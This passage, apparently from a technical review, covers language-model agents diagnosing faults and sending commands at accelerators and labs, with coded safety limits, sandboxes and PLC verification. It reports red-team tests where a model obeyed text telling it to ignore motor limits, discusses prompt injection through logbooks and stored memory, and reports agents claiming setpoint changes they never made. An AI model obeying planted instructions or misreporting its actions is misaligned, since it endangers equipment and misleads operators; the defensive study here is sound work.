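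These benchmarks use exam or survey questions, so a laboratory should also run such tests on its own past faults with confirmed causes.

### Necessarily and possibly

Checking a diagnosis against the plant takes more machinery, because several explanations usually remain open at once. Suppose the RF power in a cavity reads low, and an engineer can think of three possible situations, or "worlds":

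- World A: the klystron has failed.
- World B: the klystron is healthy, but its input signal is too weak.
- World C: the power is normal, and the meter is faulty.

"The meter reads low" is true in all three worlds, so it is necessarily true. "The klystron has failed" is true only in world A, so it is possibly true. If a second, independent meter also reads low, the engineer can drop world C, and "the power really is low" becomes necessarily true. A vacuum leak is impossible here only because the engineer did not list a world that contains one. "Necessarily true" therefore means only "true in every world the engineer listed".

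A Kripke model writes this down as M = (W, R, V). W is the set of worlds, V records which statements are true in each world, and R records which worlds count as possible from which others. The two modal operators are then:

- □p ("necessarily p") holds at a world if p is true in every world accessible from it.
- ◇p ("possibly p") holds if p is true in at least one accessible world.

A rule that begins with □ applies to the current world only if that world is accessible from itself, so a designer should make the accessibility relation R reflexive.

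### From a sensor reading to a checked diagnosis

Sulc and Hellert (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics*, combine this logic with language models for accelerator faults. Their system works in six steps:

1. A monitoring agent watches a few signals from one subsystem, such as cooling or RF power. When it detects an anomaly, a language model proposes an explanation.
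2. The model chooses a fault label from a fixed list, and software translates the label into a proposition such as `klystron_fault_reported`.
3. A central agent collects these reports, and its language model proposes a cause, for example that a cooling fault overheated the cavity.
4. Software adds the theory provisionally to the central agent's Kripke model and tests it against axioms, which are rules that experts have written. A contradiction rejects the theory.
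5. The central agent asks another agent, which holds a fixed map of the machine, whether the two subsystems are physically connected.
6. If they are, the central agent adopts the theory and removes the worlds that no longer fit.

The logic in step 4 is decidable, so an algorithm can always determine whether a theory satisfies the axioms, and it will give the same verdict every time for the same input. The weak point is the translation in step 2. If the model writes "klystron output is falling, probably because its cooling is marginal" and chooses the klystron label, the remark about cooling is lost before the check. The operator's screen should display the proposition that passed the check, because the model's prose may include claims that were not checked.

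### Three simulated faults

Sulc and Hellert tried the system on a simulated accelerator sector. The simulation has no beam, uses linear relationships and advances in discrete time steps, but it models how one component's failure affects another.

In the first scenario, a cooling valve sticks, the pressure drops, and an RF cavity overheats a little later. The system named the valve as the root cause after the map confirmed the connection. In the second, a klystron partly fails and the RF power drops at once. The system identified the klystron as the cause. The third repeats the klystron failure and adds an unrelated vacuum-pump fault one time step later, as a distraction. The system again identified the klystron.

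All three diagnoses were correct, but the paper does not name the language model, give the number of runs, or compare the system with the same model without the logic. It also describes the model's causal theories as consistently accurate. If they were, the scenarios tested the sequence of steps but not whether the axioms would reject a wrong theory.

The vacuum scenario is even less informative. Sulc and Hellert set the pressure rise below the vacuum agent's reporting threshold, so the central agent never received the distracting report. The result came from an ordinary threshold that left a real pump fault unreported, although they present it as telling signal from noise.

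A stronger test would give the central agent wrong theories, such as one that reverses cause and effect or one that presents a coincidence as a cause. Testers could then count how many wrong theories pass the axiom check and how many right ones fail it.

### What the axioms actually exclude

Reading the three published axioms closely is a cheap version of that test. The first is meant to fix the direction of cause:

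□(klystron_fault_reported → rf_power_fault_reported)

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so once both fault reports have arrived, the axiom holds whichever fault caused the other. A theory that the RF fault damaged the klystron would therefore pass, although Sulc and Hellert expect the axiom to immediately reject a theory that reverses cause and effect.

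The axiom excludes a klystron report without an RF report. This combination can occur if the RF monitor is broken or the power drop stays below the monitor's threshold, and the axiom would then rule out a correct diagnosis. Causation can also run in the reverse direction on a real machine, because power reflected from an arcing cavity can trip a klystron.

The second axiom is meant to keep two kinds of fault apart:

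□¬(cooling_fault_reported ∧ klystron_fault_reported)

Sulc and Hellert explain the rule as stating that a klystron fault and a cooling failure are not the same event. As written, however, the rule forbids both reports in the same world. Klystrons need cooling water, so a cooling failure could realistically disable one, and two separate failures are also possible on the same day. In either case, the system must discard a true report or be left with no permitted worlds.

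If no accessible world remains, every statement that begins with □ is true, because there is no world in which it fails. Software that checks only whether the axioms hold would then approve any theory, so it needs a separate test that at least one world remains.

The third axiom concerns the distraction in the vacuum scenario:

□(vacuum_fault_reported → ¬◇rf_fault_is_root_cause)

Under the axiom, an RF fault cannot be the root cause if there is a vacuum report. Sulc and Hellert give it this meaning when they introduce it, but when they discuss the results, they say it would have stopped the system from blaming the vacuum fault for the RF problem, which is the opposite. If "RF fault" includes the klystron, the axiom would have excluded the correct diagnosis as soon as the vacuum agent reported. If the klystron has its own label, the axiom leaves both the klystron and the vacuum pump as candidates,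 so it does not rule out the wrong diagnosis. The axiom also excludes a real type of fault, in which an electrical breakdown in a cavity releases gas and raises the pressure.

### A repaired set of axioms

Most of these problems arise because the axioms use reports to stand for faults and have no way to express that one fault caused another. A repaired set needs separate terms. Let fault(x) mean that component x really has a fault, and cause(x, y) that x's fault produced y's. Let path(x, y) mean that the map contains a route by which x can affect y. The following rules then hold in every world:

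- report(x) → fault(x) ∨ sensor_fault(x)
- cause(x, y) → fault(x) ∧ fault(y)
- cause(x, y) → path(x, y)
- cause(x, y) → x's fault began no later than y's, within the timing uncertainty
- root(x) ↔ fault(x), and no y has cause(y, x)

The software should also reject loops, in which two faults cause each other and neither is the root. The list of components is finite, so the software can write out each rule for every component or pair of components, which keeps the check decidable.

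A fixed list of fault labels can lead to a false diagnosis when the actual fault is not on it. Suppose a klystron is healthy but its input signal fails, and the list has no label for that. The model has to choose the nearest label, probably "klystron fault". The axioms hold and the map shows that the klystron feeds the cavity, so the system removes every other world and presents the false diagnosis as certain. The fixed list prevents the model from inventing fault names, but it also prevents it from reporting that nothing on the list fits. The list should therefore include "other", and the axioms should never be able to remove that world. Staff should rule it out only when a measurement confirms a listed cause.

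| Case | Published axioms | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model blames the RF fault for the klystron fault | Accept | Reject, unless the map includes a path for reflected power |
| Klystron fault, but the RF monitor is broken | Reject the correct diagnosis | Accept |
| Cooling and klystron both fail | No permitted world | Accept both, with or without a causal link |
| Klystron fault, then a reported vacuum fault | May exclude the klystron; never exclude the vacuum pump | Exclude the later vacuum fault as the cause of the earlier RF drop |
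| Fault outside the list | Accept the nearest label as certain | Keep "other" open until a measurement |

The repaired rules exclude fewer possibilities, so they will more often produce two or three candidates and a suggested measurement. That is a reasonable tradeoff for not excluding the true cause. Experts still have to check the map, because a missing path would make the rules reject a real cascade.

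### Letting a physics model decide

Another design leaves the diagnosis entirely to a program separate from the language model. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected GPT-4 to PRO-AID, a diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory. PRO-AID uses physical equations to find the fault, and GPT-4 explains the result to the operator.

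The demonstration used a purification loop for liquid sodium. (The paper's conclusion and an account in NEI Magazine also call it a molten-salt facility, but the plant they describe contains sodium.) In the loop's heat exchanger, hot sodium warms cooler sodium on its way back. If the flow is the same on both sides and little heat escapes, the hot side should cool by about as much as the cold side warms:

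r = (T_hot,in − T_hot,out) − (T_cold,out − T_cold,in) ≈ 0

The difference r is called a residual. A residual clearly different from zero means that a sensor or component in the equation is faulty. PRO-AID's equations are more detailed but work the same way.

Operators added a false 10 °C to the reading of thermocouple TC 117 at the hot outlet. In the simplified equation, this lowers r by 10 °C although the sodium has not changed. About a minute later, five of PRO-AID's residuals had moved away from zero. It took that long for the change to become statistically distinguishable from noise. All five equations use TC 117, while each of the other three thermocouples is missing from one of them. PRO-AID compared the pattern with its stored fault signatures and correctly identified TC 117.

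GPT-4 could not change this diagnosis, but it could still explain the data badly. When asked about TC 119, a healthy thermocouple, it described a steadily rising average and less consistent readings over time, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was right, but the explanation did little to support it. For TC 117, the model had treated increases in the same two statistics as signs of a fault. Those increases were sudden, which may be the relevant difference, but the explanation for TC 119 did not mention this. An operator's display should show PRO-AID's diagnosis and residuals directly, with the model's text beside them.

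Dave and colleagues tested a single injected sensor fault, so the demonstration provides little evidence about real component failures or two faults at once. PRO-AID also needs calibrated equations and enough sensors, which a laboratory may have for a cooling loop but not for every part of an accelerator.

*DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (2026) uses expert-written logic where PRO-AID uses physics. The logic makes the diagnosis, and a language model interprets logs and notes when the logic calls for it. In a semiconductor case study, the time to detect a fault fell from 7.4 hours with conventional monitoring to 1.2 hours with the hybrid system, and the F1 score rose from 0.59 to 0.83. This comparison does not separate the language model's contribution from that of the logic.

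This system also uses fuzzy logic, which gives each condition a degree of truth. If a rule requires at least 80.0 °C, true-or-false logic treats a reading of 79.9 °C as a complete failure. Fuzzy logic gives the condition a truth value of 0.99, so the tiny deviation does not overturn the diagnosis. An accelerator team could use the same method for readings near an alarm threshold.

### Letting a language model draft the diagnostic model

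The main obstacle to these designs is the amount of expert time it takes to write equations and logic by hand. A language model can draft them before the plant runs, when engineers have time to correct them.

In *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2025) used GPT-4 to draft a functional model of a simplified emergency feedwater system for a nuclear plant. The draft links the system's goal to functions, components and success conditions through AND and OR gates. Over five runs, GPT-4 got an average of 18.2 of 19 components and 30.8 of 33 gates right.

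At 93% accuracy per gate, all 33 gates would be right in only about 10% of drafts if gate errors were independent. One wrong gate can greatly change the result. In this system, a function needs all three water storage tanks, so an AND gate joins them. If each tank works with probability 0.9, the function succeeds with probability 0.9³, or 0.73. Replacing AND with OR raises the calculated probability to 0.999, and the model would show the function as healthy even with two tanks out of service.

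GPT-4 also checked its own drafts between steps, but errors still got through. Marandi and colleagues call for expert review and note that one missing element can break the path the model follows to trace a fault. They leave broader tests with paraphrased questions to future work.

Sztyber-Betley and colleagues asked language models to do more of the diagnostic work on 23 arithmetic and logic circuits. The models had to find sets of equations with one more equation than unknowns. The extra equation provides a check like PRO-AID's residuals. They then had to find which checks failed and which faulty components could explain the failures. OpenAI's o3-mini scored an average F1 of 0.92 for finding the failed checks and 0.78 for the final diagnoses. Each step started from correct inputs, so errors could not carry over from one step to the next as they would in use.

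The models did badly on healthy circuits, reporting conflicts where no check had failed. Results also varied considerably between runs, and Sztyber-Betley and colleagues concluded that the models could not replace diagnostic algorithms. Newer models would probably do much better, but once the equations exist, conventional software can already compute the equation sets and diagnoses exactly. A language model is more useful for drafting the equations from drawings and manuals.

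Engineers can test such a draft thoroughly before using it. With 19 components, they can simulate the failure of each one in turn and compare the predicted effects with what the plant's designers expect. These 19 tests would reveal a wrong AND or OR gate between the storage tanks. Testing every pair adds 171 cases, which software can run in moments.

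## Enforcing limits on commands and generated code

Engineers can spend days correcting a draft fault model before it affects the plant, but a command to a live magnet takes effect almost at once. Software therefore has to accept or refuse the command without knowing whether the language model's reasoning was sound.

### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write the limits into its prompt, for example "never move this motor beyond 50 mm". This makes an unsafe command less likely but not impossible, because the model still samples each token from a probability distribution, which other text in the prompt can shift. Ordinary code in the tool layer can enforce the limit by rejecting any requested position above 50 mm, whatever the model wrote.

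Tripathi and colleagues measured the difference using the motor controls of APEXA, their agent at the APS. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the right response was always to refuse, and ran them on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a simulated EPICS controller in place of the motors. In one version, the safety rules existed only in a prompt of about 700 tokens. In the other, the server ran five checks in code before sending a motor command: position limits, limit switches, move size, velocity, and the duration of a jog (a continuous movement).

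| Unsafe command | Safety prompt only | Five coded checks |
|---|---|---|
| One move across more than half of the motor's travel | 9 | 0 |
| Target outside the permitted range | 4 | 0 |
| Obeying text that tells the model to ignore the limits | 1 | 0 |
| Several motors moving at once without an interlock | 1 | 0 |
| The other four types | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 200 trials | 15 | 0 |

Under the prompt, all four models failed at least once. The 7.5% failure rate comes from a single pass in May 2026 through scenarios designed to provoke failures, so it does not predict how often an agent would fail on ordinary requests. Most of the failures were long moves, which a model may treat as safe if the destination is allowed.

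The zero follows from the code, so repeating the same scenarios would give the same result unless the code has a bug. But it holds only for the hazards that the five checks cover. None of the checks compares the positions of two motors, so they would allow a move that could make two arms collide while each stays within its own range. The rule that limits a move to half the travel blocks one move of 60% but not two moves of 30%. Because every scenario called for a refusal, a server that refused all commands would also have scored zero. A laboratory that repeats this test should add legitimate commands and count how many the checks block.

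Stating the limits in the prompt is still useful, because a model that doesn't know them wastes commands. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents change setpoints on a working plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The agents knew the goal but had to learn from refusals which one setpoint they could change in each run and what its limits were. Over 14 runs they sent 61 commands to the safety layer, which refused 25. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The agents still reached the target band in 12 runs.

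Eleven of the 25 refused commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint, so not all 25 should be counted as dangerous. Knowledge of the plant gives an agent more ways to pursue its goal, including some that the laboratory has not authorised.

### One setpoint command through the layers

Suppose an operator at a light source asks an agent to shift the beam slightly at one beamline, and the agent requests an increase in a corrector magnet's current from 2.0 to 2.6 amperes (A). In a well-protected design, this command must pass through eight layers.

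**Permitted channels.** The tool layer looks up the PV in a list of channels that the agent may write to. Hellert and colleagues' framework at the ALS supports lists of both permitted and forbidden channels. A permitted list is safer because the agent can't write to a newly installed device until somebody adds it. This layer stops a write to a radiation interlock or to an invented PV name. It doesn't stop a write to the wrong corrector, such as the one in the next sector, if that corrector is also on the list.

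If the correct setting is +2.6 A and the permitted range is −5 to +5 A, a range check rejects 26 A, a likely result of a misplaced decimal point. It accepts −2.6 A, which would push the beam the wrong way.

**Rate of change.** A step limit of 0.5 A blocks a requested change of 0.6 A. The agent can then request two steps of 0.3 A. Engineers may want this, since they can check the beam between steps. But a step limit alone does not limit the total change, so Joo and Kim's layer also limits the hourly and cumulative change and enforces a wait between changes. Such limits can be too tight. One of their tasks was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, but raising the supply-air setpoint by 1 °C warmed it by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C. The cumulative limit of 3 °C on the setpoint therefore allowed the chamber to warm by about 0.5 °C, enough to enter the target band but not to reach its middle. One agent kept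 requesting further increases until five refusals in a row ended the run.

**Machine state.** Next, the software checks what the machine is doing and refuses the change if, for example, experiments are taking data. It should do this immediately before the write, because the state may have changed since the agent made its plan. The check can still rely on old information. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine whose list of active alarms doesn't clear until an operator resets it, so the list shows only that an alarm has occurred since the last reset.

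A permitted value can also be wrong for the present beam. For example, a study group might change the focusing so that the beam passes closer to the wall near this corrector. A setting of 2.6 A, harmless in the usual configuration, would then lose the beam. If the control system labels both configurations "machine study", the check cannot distinguish them.

**Exclusive lock.** Du and colleagues recommend a single lock shared by every route that can change an instrument, including agents, graphical programs, notebooks and scripts. The lock records who holds it and for which equipment, expires safely if the holder crashes, and lets an operator revoke it. BAIT MCP, the tool server at the APS beamlines, gets some of this protection from the program that runs the scans. That program handles only one scan or write at a time, so it rejects writes during a scan but still allows readings. It cannot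 detect commands from other EPICS clients or a person moving a motor by hand.

On a storage ring, the feedback system that steers the beam may write to the same corrector as an agent. A lock that covers only agents would not stop the two from working against each other. To avoid conflicts with people, Joo and Kim's layer refuses a command if somebody has recently changed the plant. Nobody did so during the 14 runs, so the runs do not show whether this check works.

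**EPICS gateway.** A script that opens its own connection to the control system would bypass every check described so far. An EPICS gateway is a program that relays requests between two networks and can refuse some of them. Du and colleagues recommend a separate gateway for agents that is read-only by default and allows writes only to the channels a particular workflow needs to change. Changes to the agent's code cannot lift this restriction, and the gateway is also a convenient place to log the agent's traffic and limit its rate. They consider the gateway the most robust place to separate read access from write access. It works only if the agent's computer has no other route to the control system. A gateway that checks only channel names will pass any value sent to a writable channel.

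If the laboratory generates the channel lists for the tool layer and the gateway from the same file, both will allow any channel that the file wrongly permits, which makes the file a common cause of failure.

**Device controller.** A power supply rejects a current above its rating, and a motor stops at its limit switch, but any command within the hardware's physical limits gets through. On Penkov and colleagues' machine, a successful reply means only that the software has accepted the request. In one case, the software accepted a command in the wrong form and discarded it without logging anything, so the agent treated a power supply as on when it was off. The tool layer should therefore confirm each command with a fresh reading from the device, not from the setpoint PV.

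Joo and Kim's layer reads back each value it writes and records every command. The record showed that in at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with read-back values. A layer that only inspects commands cannot catch these false reports, because there is no command to inspect. Catching them requires a check on the reports themselves, such as APEXA's execution guard.

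**Machine protection.** If the corrector pushes the beam towards the wall, the beam loss monitors trigger a dump. This prevents damage, but every experiment loses its beam. The earlier layers exist mainly to avoid that lost beam time and to limit the number of demands on the interlocks.

A command can pass all eight layers and still not produce the intended result. Penkov and colleagues' agent wrote a recipe for an X-ray mirror made of 30 pairs of thin films, with each pair meant to be 6.85 nm thick. The recipe passed validation without warnings and ran twice without an alarm, but the pairs came out about 20% too thick, at 8.25 nm in one run and 8.19 nm in the other. This was mainly because carbon was being deposited 30% faster than the laboratory's calibration record indicated. In an earlier run, the recipe completed every step on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load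 the glass.

Limits on individual settings could not have caught the thickness error, because every setting was allowed. An X-ray measurement of the finished mirrors revealed it. After the agent received the results, its next two recipes came within 2.3% and 0.8% of the target. The equivalent at an accelerator is to measure the beam after a change, using an instrument the agent neither chose nor controls.

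### Limits that depend on the state of the plant

A fixed range has to be safe in the worst conditions, so it is stricter than necessary the rest of the time. A safety filter instead calculates the limit from the present state of the plant. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, give the usual mathematical form. It starts from a plant model, which here means equations for how the plant behaves:

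dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

The state x might include temperatures and pressures, and u is the command. The function f describes what the plant does by itself, and g describes the effect of the command. Engineers then choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. In a simple version, the filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and the plant may approach the boundary quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall any further, so the plant stays in the safe set. If the agent requests a command that breaks the condition, the filter applies the closest one that satisfies it:

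minimise |u − u_requested|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

Engineers must also show that, in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the system may reach a state where the filter has no permitted command to apply.

As an invented example, take a magnet coil that must stay below 60 °C and has cooling water at 20 °C. The current I heats the coil and the water cools it:

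dT/dt = 0.00004 · I² − 0.01 · (T − 20)

with time in seconds and current in amperes. Let h = 60 − T and α = 0.02 per second. The filter then allows up to 132 A when the coil is at 30 °C, 112 A at 50 °C and 100 A at 60 °C. A fixed limit would have to be 100 A at all times.

How well the filter works depends on how accurate its equations are. Suppose deposits in the pipe halve the cooling, but the filter still uses the old value of 0.01. If the agent always requests as much current as the filter allows, the coil will settle at about 73 °C. A thermal switch on the coil would still work, because it does not depend on the equations. Engineers can also use the measured water flow in the filter, or add a margin for the error they expect.

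The alternative is to leave the agent in charge until the plant gets close to trouble, then switch to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the plant safe from then on. The agent's command may run for the next interval Δ only if the plant stays safe throughout and

x(t + Δ) is in R for every disturbance that the design allows

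The predicted state must be safe, and a controller must still be able to keep the system safe from there. A tank that is 99% full has not overflowed, but if its inlet valve takes ten seconds to close, an overflow may already be unavoidable. The switch has to happen earlier, while closing the valve can still prevent an overflow.

For a stored beam, the backup controller can be as simple as the beam dump, which has only one action and is triggered by the machine protection system. It is harder to avoid needing the dump, for example by returning the magnets to their last good settings before the beam is lost.

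A backup is also useful when the agent stops replying. Du and Chan treat a failed model call like a lost network message, so the control loop holds the last setting it received. This works well for a corrector magnet, but it would keep a tank filling if the last setting left the valve open, so engineers need to choose a fallback for each device.

Both methods need a measurement of the state and a plant model with a known error. Engineers can often get these for cooling water, vacuum or a single magnet. They are much harder to get for the beam, because hundreds of magnets have small alignment errors that nobody knows exactly, and particles at the edge of the beam respond to them in nonlinear ways. Monitors measure the beam's position at certain points but not the path of every particle. A laboratory may have a simulation that is good enough to design the machine but not know how far it could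 be wrong on a given day. Until it knows this, it is safer to use filters on the slow subsystems, and fixed limits and machine protection for the beam.

Du and Chan consider the field's central open problem to be the lack of stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop. Their template for such a proof assumes that the model's errors are bounded. A hallucinated number can be any size, but a range check limits it. If the tool layer accepts only −5 to +5 A, the rest of the proof can assume that no request outside that range reaches the magnet.

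### Programs that a model writes

A script can contain hundreds of commands, with loops and conditions that determine which of them run. It can also do things unrelated to the machine, such as deleting files.

The ALS assistant checks the Python that its model writes with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. This easily catches direct use of a forbidden operation, but it can't catch every disguised use, because a general-purpose language has endless ways to express the same thing. A list of permitted operations is again safer than a list of forbidden ones, although it will reject some legitimate programs that use constructions not on the list.

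The program needs to run in a sandbox like the ALS assistant's container. Du and colleagues recommend an account without special privileges, where only the necessary files are visible and the experiment's input data are read-only. The sandbox should also cap memory and running time and restrict network access to approved services. Passwords and keys should stay inside the tools that use them, where the agent's code cannot read them. These measures protect the computer and its data, but they do not stop the program from sending a bad setpoint through a legitimate tool.

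Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, add a trial run and a separate authorisation for each call. Their machine at Duke University holds a charged atom and a charged molecule in electric fields and manipulates them with lasers. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes its own experiments. Each program goes through the following steps:

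1. A static check looks for forbidden constructions.
2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the program and records every operation that it would send to the hardware, such as a frequency, a voltage or a pulse.
3. Software compares each operation with the limits for that device.
4. If everything passes, the software issues a single-use token that is valid only for that exact call. The hardware interface accepts no call without a token.

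A person has to authorise the sensitive operations. The automatic decision does not involve a language model, so the same script and limits always give the same verdict. The two most hazardous devices are the valve for oxygen gas and the oven that supplies the atoms. The filter refuses any program that operates the valve, and the agent has no connection to the oven. The oven's protection is stronger because it does not depend on the filter working.

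Wang and colleagues then attacked their own filter on a second machine, at the University of Maryland, with live control hardware but no ions. They used 1,932 test scripts and about 250 tests of the filter's internal interfaces. The filter rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, even when the excess built up over repeated passes through a loop. Attempts to reuse a token or transfer an approval to a modified script all failed. The filter also approved all 631 programs in a control set of realistic calibrations. This matters as much as the blocked attacks, because staff will look for a way around a filter that keeps rejecting good work.

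The tests also exposed several gaps. Rewritten code could get past the static check. The simulator did not reproduce every advanced feature of the devices. A separate tool that scans the program library could run a new file before any review, and the team allows this for now because it makes the agent more efficient.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the filter treats devices missing from the configuration. According to the design description, the filter blocks a program that uses such a device and refers it to a person. According to the list of known boundaries, the filter lets the undeclared channel through. Any laboratory that adopts the software should check which is true by trying to operate a harmless dummy device that is missing from the configuration.

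Programs that react to measurements are harder to check. The simulator returns "no light detected" for every measurement, so it follows only one path through the program, while 20 yes-or-no measurements allow more than a million. The filter rejects such programs when it recognises them, and its guarantee covers only programs whose operations do not depend on a measurement. This suited the calibrations at Duke, but accelerator scripts often contain a line such as "if the beam current drops, restore the old settings", and a trial with a steady simulated beam would never run the restore step. The tool layer therefore has to check each command again when the script runs on the real machine.

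To save time, the filter stores scripts that have passed and approves identical copies without another simulation. But if an operator later tightens a limit, the old approvals remain valid until the operator cancels them by hand. A simple remedy would be to tie each approval to a version of the limits file, so that any change to the file cancels the approval.

An accelerator laboratory could get much of the benefit without simulating the beam. In the ALS scan of the insertion devices, the script sent about 60 gap settings to each device. A dummy controller that only accepts and records writes would have produced the full list before any device moved. Software could then check every entry, and the operator could review a list of movements instead of Python code.

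Penkov and colleagues reduced the problem by having their agent write recipes in the deposition machine's own format, which has fewer operations to check than Python. The agent's access key did not allow direct commands to devices. The control application checked each request against the key and applied the same interlocks that stop a human operator. The validator still has to check every operation the format allows, and it ignored misspelt parameter names, which caused one of the first attempts on the real machine to stop. Nobody has deliberately tried to break these protections. Penkov founded the company that sells the control software, though the paper lists 16 defects in the software and its surroundings.

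### Formal checking of controller code

Many vacuum, cooling and interlock systems run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged industrial computers that repeat a short cycle of reading inputs, running a program and setting outputs. Language models can write these programs, often in the language Structured Text, but a program that compiles can still control the plant wrongly.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested eight models on 301 coding tasks in four configurations, producing 9,632 results. About 84% compiled, but only 72% behaved correctly when run, so roughly one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong. The paper's method, which repairs compilation errors and uses tests written in advance to choose a program, raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%.

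*PLCWorld* (2026) connects the programs to simulated plants and finds lower success rates. Each model wrote 100 programs three times over, and each set faced 473 test cases:

| Model | Test cases passed (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 |

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, and stronger models than these are now available. But a laboratory needs to know whether a particular program is correct, and it cannot tell that from a high average score.

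Formal verification can establish whether code meets some of its requirements. An engineer states a property, such as "the beam permit is never on while the door is open", and a program called a model checker either finds a sequence of inputs that violates it or proves that none exists. Ordinary testing cannot try every sequence, because ten yes-or-no inputs over five cycles already give about 10¹⁵ of them.

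CERN developed PLCverif for this purpose. According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a paper that presents a rival tool, PLCverif has been used in production since 2019 for safety-critical programs at CERN and at GSI, the heavy-ion laboratory in Germany. In the personnel protection system of CERN's SPS accelerator, PLCverif found safety violations that manual review had missed. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes a safety-critical case that CERN and GSI worked on together. These programs show that the method works on real accelerator code, but there seems to be no published pass rate for model-written programs checked with PLCverif.

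*ESBMC-PLC+* also describes the limits of PLCverif, which accepts only Siemens versions of the PLC languages. Its main engine proves a property only for a limited number of cycles, and programs with timers and counters can overwhelm the engine that doesn't have that limit. Interlocks often use timers. If a controller runs a cycle every 10 milliseconds and the program waits 30 seconds before permitting beam, the wait lasts 3,000 cycles. A proof that covers only the first 100 cycles does not check what happens when the program permits beam.

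Buyers of a "formally verified" code generator need to know what the checker examined, because it may not be the finished program. *PLCWorld* discusses two such generators. LLM4PLC formally checks a separate description of the plan, also written by a language model. The finished program only has to compile, which 99 out of 100 did. Agents4PLC checks properties of the code itself, for the part of the language it supports.

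The properties need as much scrutiny. Suppose a language model assumes that a door switch reads "true" when the door is closed, but the switch actually reads "true" when the door is open. If the same model writes the program and the property, both will contain the mistake and the proof will succeed, although the real system permits beam with the door open. Engineers should therefore write the properties themselves, using the wiring drawings. They also need at least one property that requires the machine to work, because a program that never permits beam satisfies every rule about when beam is forbidden.

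None of this gives model-written interlock logic an accepted route under ISO/IEC TR 5469. A laboratory can start with PLC programs outside its safety functions, where a proof usefully supplements testing and a missed error does less harm.

### Hostile text in plant documents

Agents read logbook entries, manuals, e-mails and error messages, which reach the model in the same input as the operator's request. The model cannot reliably separate information from instructions, so anyone who can add to a logbook, or to a manual that the laboratory downloads, may be able to influence the agent. One of the 15 unsafe commands in the APEXA test followed an instruction to ignore the limits. Wang and colleagues assume that misleading text in a log or error message could lead their agent to write unsafe code, which is one reason their protection does not depend on the agent behaving correctly.

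Restricting what an agent can do after reading a document is more dependable than searching the document for suspicious phrases, although a search will catch crude attempts at prompt injection. Text in a logbook cannot add a PV to the permitted list, widen a range or issue a token if these controls are kept outside the model and the agent has no permission to change them. An agent that reads documents from outside the laboratory should preferably have no write access in the same session. If another agent needs the findings, software can check and pass on a few fixed fields, such as a device name and a number.

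Stored notes need the same care because many agents save lessons for later, and a hostile sentence in a note could affect sessions in which nobody opens the original document. Du and colleagues want every proposed addition to shared memory to have a recorded source, pass expert review before agents use it, and be reversible.

Hostile text can still lead the model to issue a command that the limits allow, such as a setting that is within range but spoils an experiment. It can also lead the model to give the operator harmful advice, such as a recommendation to bypass an interlock. Checks on the agent's commands can't stop the operator from following that advice, so the rule against bypassing an interlock on the model's diagnosis alone matters here too. The model's answer should also show the passage behind the recommendation and where it came from.

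## What an operator's approval adds

An operator can stop a harmful command that passes every coded limit. Most systems in this field rely on operator approval, and the ALS requires it for every write. Its value depends on how many wrong proposals operators notice. Hellert and colleagues do not report how many plans the ALS operators rejected, so the evidence has to come from other instruments and other fields.

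### An error that people noticed

In *TEM Agent*, Wall, Pattison and colleagues (2025) connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to an electron microscope at Berkeley Lab's Molecular Foundry. One test was tomography, in which the microscope tilts the sample between images so that software can combine views from many angles into a 3D image. According to The News International's *AI electron microscope*, Claude changed the scanning direction instead of the tilt on its first attempt. That only rotates the image in its own plane and doesn't show the sample from a new angle.

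Wall and colleagues do not recount this episode in their main text, but they describe a likely cause. The model was inconsistent about which microscope settings "tilt" and "rotation" referred to. The team gave it a short text explaining the local vocabulary, for example that a tilt series means changing the stage angle called alpha by 1 to 2 degrees, refocusing, taking an image and repeating. The text made the model more consistent, and the assistant later completed a series from 0 to 20 degrees in 5-degree steps.

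A range check would not have caught the error, because changing the scan direction is a normal operation that users of the same microscope perform when they record "rotation series" to remove scanning artefacts. An operator asked to approve "rotate by 5 degrees" could easily have thought it was right. But anyone who knew the experiment could have seen the mistake on the instrument, because alpha would have stayed at zero.

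These were good conditions for human review. The reviewers were experts testing a new tool, the error was visible, and the team had designed each tool so that misuse would not damage the microscope. The intended users are less well prepared. AZoM's *DOE Facility Automates Nanoscale Material Characterization Using Electron Microscopy* (2026), a reprint of the laboratory's announcement, mentions visitors who arrive with one semester of coursework. Wall and colleagues say that nothing replaces an experienced operator, who needs time at the manual controls to gain that experience. Operators get less of that practice when an assistant takes over the manual work.

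### How people treat automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may act on wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the automation did not flag it.

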